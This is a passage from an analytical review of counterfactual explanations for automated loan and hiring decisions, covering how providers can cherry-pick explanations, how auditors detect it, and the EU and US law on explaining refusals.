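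Evidence about which plans people like is open to a serious objection when the participants are only pretending to be applicants. They can agree to borrow a third less without having to cancel the building work that the loan was for. Some crowd-workers who used GAM Coach seem to have drawn on their own lives, such as one who rejected a plan because "My income is fixed", but others may have chosen whatever let them finish. De Toni and colleagues think a realistic test would need people who feel that a machine has made an unfair decision about their own lives, which is hard to arrange.

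The objection is weaker for tests of prediction, where there is a right answer and researchers can compare groups of equally unmotivated people. Boredom could hide a real benefit in such a test, but it is unlikely to produce a false one. The effect of a personal stake is harder to predict. A refused applicant might read an explanation more carefully than a volunteer would, but might also be too eager to believe that a plan is achievable.

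A lender could run the missing experiment by randomly giving refused applicants different kinds of counterfactual and recording how many later got a loan and repaid it. This would test whether the explanations help applicants rather than what applicants think of them. But applicants would have to rely on the lender to run the test and publish the result, even if the most helpful explanations were ones it would rather not give.

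## Providers who choose in their own interest, and what the law requires

A lender whose model relies on gender has a reason to hide the counterfactuals that reveal this. It rarely needs to lie, because a refusal usually has other valid counterfactuals that leave gender unchanged. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues imagine an applicant, Alice, whose lender tells her that it would have approved her if she had earned up to 10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and receives the loan. The lender's explanation was true, but it left out that she would also have been approved the first time if she had been a man, so Alice never learned that she had grounds for a complaint.

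### When a choice counts as cherry-picking

Every provider has to choose among counterfactuals, so choosing is not misconduct in itself. Hinns and colleagues call it cherry-picking when the provider departs from its own ranking rule. For a factual case x, the admissible explanations are all those that the provider's methods can produce for its models:

E(x) = {A(f, x) : f in F, A in M}

Here F is the set of models and M is the set of methods. The same method run with a different random seed counts as a different method. A scoring function u(x, e) measures how good each explanation e is, and a tie-breaking rule turns the scores into a strict ranking. A provider cherry-picks if it shows any explanation other than the top-ranked one.

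In their loan example, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have approved any of these five alternatives:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
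| 4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the provider's rule is to change as few features as possible, the provider shows the first alternative and the applicant learns that her gender mattered. A provider that would rather show the third can look at the candidates and then announce a different rule, which is to pick the one with the smallest Euclidean distance from the applicant. Hinns and colleagues compute this distance by scaling income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the table and counting a change of gender or job type as 1. The first alternative is then √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 from the applicant and the third is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025, so the provider can show the third. By Manhattan distance, the two would tie at 1.3.

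Both rules are standard, so neither would look suspicious to an outsider. The provider cheated by choosing between them after seeing which explanation each would select.

### What an auditor can find out

An auditor is in the best position when the provider hands over its model, code, random seeds and ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues simulated this with census data on income, a random forest and the random-search version of DiCE. Ten seeds gave up to ten candidates per case. The simulated provider secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. (The printed formula gives those counterfactuals a score of plus 100,000, which would put them first, so a minus sign seems to be missing.)

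When the provider claimed to rank by Euclidean distance, the auditor could catch it by recomputing the ranking, because some of the explanations shown were not the closest. The provider was much harder to catch when it claimed to rank by the number of changed features, because many candidates tied on that measure. The first ten explanations were all consistent with the stated rule, and only eight of the first 100 cases exposed the provider. If 8% of all cases would do so, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of missing them all (0.92¹⁰), but checking 50 reduces that chance to less than 2%. Checking more cases helps only if the auditor knows the candidates the provider chose from.

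An auditor without the seeds might look for signs of cherry-picking in the quality of the explanations, assuming that avoiding certain features makes them worse. Hinns and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 cases, varying the random seeds of the model and the search. One run in each pair could change any feature, while the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average. DiCE's random search stops at the first valid counterfactual it finds, and having fewer features to try can keep it from making pointless changes. An auditor who took sparse explanations as a sign of honesty would therefore sometimes prefer a provider that was hiding sensitive features.

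These tests cover one dataset and one family of search programs, and DiCE's random search does little to find the best counterfactual. An exact solver gives providers fewer excuses for the counterfactual they show. With a fixed model and distance measure, the solver always finds the same smallest change unless several tie, and an auditor with access to the model can check the result.

People who see only the explanations are in a much weaker position, even if a group of refused applicants compare their letters. They could prove cherry-picking by finding one admissible explanation that ranks higher than the one the provider showed. To rule it out, they would have to check every admissible explanation, and they can't tell which explanations are admissible without knowing the models and methods. Hinns and colleagues prove this for the extreme case where the provider could have used any model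 and any method. Every possible counterfactual is then admissible, and in general no finite check can show that none ranks higher than the one shown.

Applicants can sometimes catch a provider that misdescribes its model. Suppose a lender says its model is linear, but the model approves one gender only above an income of 50,000 and the other only up to 50,000. Some refused applicants will be told that they should have earned more, and others that they should have earned less. In a linear model, extra income always moves the score in the same direction, so the lender's description must be false. But applicants can catch only a false claim this way, and a lender with a complex model can avoid detection by making no claim about the model.

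### Fixing the rule in advance

Because detection is unreliable, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand. They say providers should disclose their settings, random seeds and computing budgets, and should state the budgets in numbers of evaluations rather than in time, because some computers do more in a minute than others. They also suggest that each industry agree on its own standards for ranking rules, methods and limits on what a counterfactual may change.

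Publishing a seed makes an explanation reproducible, but it doesn't show how many other seeds the provider tried first. Suppose one seed in ten produces a counterfactual that leaves out gender. A provider that tries 44 seeds has a 99% chance of finding at least one such seed (1 − 0.9⁴⁴), and can then publish that seed along with all its code. If a regulator had set the seed before the application arrived, the chance would have been 10%.

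A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Hinns and colleagues' definition of cherry-picking assumes that the ranking rule is sound, and they leave open how to judge that. Under this definition, a lender that announced it would show only actionable changes, and did so, would never be cherry-picking, however heavily its model relied on gender. An auditor with access to the model can test for reliance on gender more directly by changing only the gender in each record and counting how many decisions change.

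### Honest reasons to show only a few

Some providers limit what they show because counterfactuals can help a competitor copy their model. A minimal counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or just beyond it. If the model is linear and has d features, the boundary is flat, and d points on it are generally enough to determine it. Three counterfactuals therefore reveal the rule of a lender that uses three features, while a scorecard with 20 features would take about 20. The boundary of a neural network is curved, so each counterfactual describes only the part of the boundary near it, and copying the model takes many more.

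The other risk is to the people in the training data. A program that explains a refusal by pointing to the nearest approved customer shows the applicant a real person's record. Suppose the record lists an income of 55 thousand, three years in the job and no late payments. An applicant who recognises a colleague from the first two details learns the colleague's payment history. The lender can reduce this risk by showing only combinations that many customers share.

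Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite earlier research on both risks and note that techniques for protecting privacy work only if the number of queries is limited. They don't measure how large either risk is, so it is hard to say how strict a limit should be. For a simple model, showing each applicant only one counterfactual gives little protection from copying, since a broker with hundreds of refused clients can pool their explanations. Neither risk is a reason to let the provider decide which counterfactual to show, because a provider that shows only one can still choose it by a fixed rule.

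### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

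Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant that people could demand an explanation of a particular decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A woman had been unable to get a mobile phone contract for ten euros because of an automated credit assessment. According to the heise online report *ECJ*, the data that the credit agency disclosed to her showed very good creditworthiness, so it did not explain the refusal.

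The judgment requires the organisation to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court of Justice added that it "could" be appropriate to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation, though the court did not use that term.

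The word "could" means that a counterfactual is an acceptable way to explain a decision, but not a required one. The Court's summary of the judgment contains no rule for choosing which variation to describe. The duty to explain which data the organisation used may do more to prevent cherry-picking. If Alice's lender used her gender, a letter that mentions only her income and years of work would probably not meet this duty, even though its counterfactual is true.

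Organisations can't refuse to disclose information simply by calling their model a trade secret. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, they must give the information they want to protect to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An authority reviewing this information could also check how the provider chose its counterfactual, which the applicant can't do.

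Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, creates a second right. The current text, given by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk in *Article 86*, applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person may then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The text doesn't mention counterfactuals.

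High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) note in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry. They explain that lawmakers deliberately made Article 86 broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, so it also covers decisions in which a human takes a real part. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR now covers more than it seemed to. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that this ruling removed much of the need for a separate right, and a contribution from the research programme AlgoSoc also predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical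 effect.

Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that amendments adopted in July 2026 did not change this date. However, those amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers until 2 December 2027, including most of the article that defines which systems are high-risk. They also largely exempt systems already in use before those rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027, and even then a lender that keeps its old model might not owe an explanation under it. The GDPR's duties continue to apply in the meantime.

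Those duties may change too. The reform package the Commission proposed in November 2025 also covered the GDPR, according to the law firm DORDA (2026).

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations from over 30 countries, wants more detailed rules. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that the Court's reasoning about the GDPR should also apply to Article 86, so that an explanation must contain enough for the person to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC also asks for official guidelines telling organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons whenever they refuse to explain. Its proposals do not address how an organisation should choose among several true explanations.

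### Principal reasons in US credit law

American credit law deals with the choice of reasons more directly. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell them they can ask for the reasons. Telling someone only that their score was too low is not enough. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

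A principal reason contains much less information than a counterfactual. Under the commentary, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could write "length of employment" without mentioning that four more years would have been enough. But it must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how that factor relates to creditworthiness.

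Which factors count as principal depends on how the lender compares them. The commentary describes two acceptable methods and allows others that give similar results. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, and the other compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. For the lender's applicant, the two methods can disagree:

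| | Income | Years in job | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 40 | 10 | −10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 45 | 25 | −10 |
| Average of all applicants | 60 | 15 | −5 |

The applicant lost the most points on time in the job (15) when compared with those who narrowly passed, but on income (20) when compared with everyone. A lender with three features can list every factor that counted against the applicant, but if it has fifty, the four that the applicant reads about depend on the method. A lender free to switch methods between applicants would have the same opportunity as the provider that changes its distance measure.

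### Contesting a decision by asking questions

Both legal systems leave it to the organisation to prepare the explanation. Huang and Grote argue that this is a poor basis for contesting a decision. They consider a decision contestable when the person affected receives information they can use to demand that the organisation revoke it. The information need not prove the decision wrong, but it must show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review.

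Someone who wants to overturn a refusal, like an auditor looking for faults, often needs counterfactuals that are useless for recourse, such as a change of race or gender. The person's interests also conflict with the organisation's, because an organisation that reveals its own mistake may lose trust or face a lawsuit.

Huang and Grote argue that even the best-ranked counterfactual can be the wrong one to show. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have selected if he had had one more year of experience, which is the smallest change, or if he had been white. A provider that shows him only the smallest change is following its rule and isn't cherry-picking by Hinns and colleagues' definition, but Kenji learns nothing about the discrimination. Huang and Grote hold that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, however low it ranks.

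A provider also can't easily predict which counterfactuals a person will need. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. The counterfactual that he would have got an interview with better test results was useful to him because he also had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition had not affected his work. The same counterfactual might not help an applicant without such reports, and an algorithm given only the test scores can't distinguish between the two applicants.

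They therefore propose letting people put a limited number of what-if queries to the model themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Such queries leave the provider nothing to select. The provider could still lie about the answer, but an auditor could catch the lie by running the same query.

Huang and Grote raise several objections to their own proposal:

- **Limits on queries.** Protecting the model and its training data requires a limit, but each query that the limit rules out might have been the one that revealed the problem.
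- **Not knowing what to ask.** They compare the person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own habits better than anyone but can't tell which of them matters. The case worker is meant to solve this, as a good doctor would.
- **Cost and fairness.** Case workers are expensive, and people who understand a model can change their details to suit it. Those who are already well off tend to be better at this. Some critics also object to holding algorithms to a higher standard of openness than human decision makers.

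If a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debts, a well-chosen query could reveal the error to the applicant, but Huang and Grote point out that it would be easier to show every applicant their record and ask whether it is correct. Queries are less informative about indirect discrimination. For example, if a model uses postcodes and has no feature for race, nobody can ask what it would have decided about a person of another race. And if an employee makes the final decision, a query reveals only what the model would have recommended.

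The number of possible combinations of protected features is a less serious problem than Huang and Grote suggest. A model might reject someone who differs from the actual applicant only in race, and someone who differs only in gender, but accept someone who differs in both. With n such features, each with two possible values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 1,023 for ten features. A person with only a handful of queries could not test them all, but a computer can run 1,023 variations of one application through most credit models in moments. A supervisory authority with access to the model could do this for every refusal and tell people which changes to protected features would have reversed the decision, so they would not have to guess which combinations to ask about.
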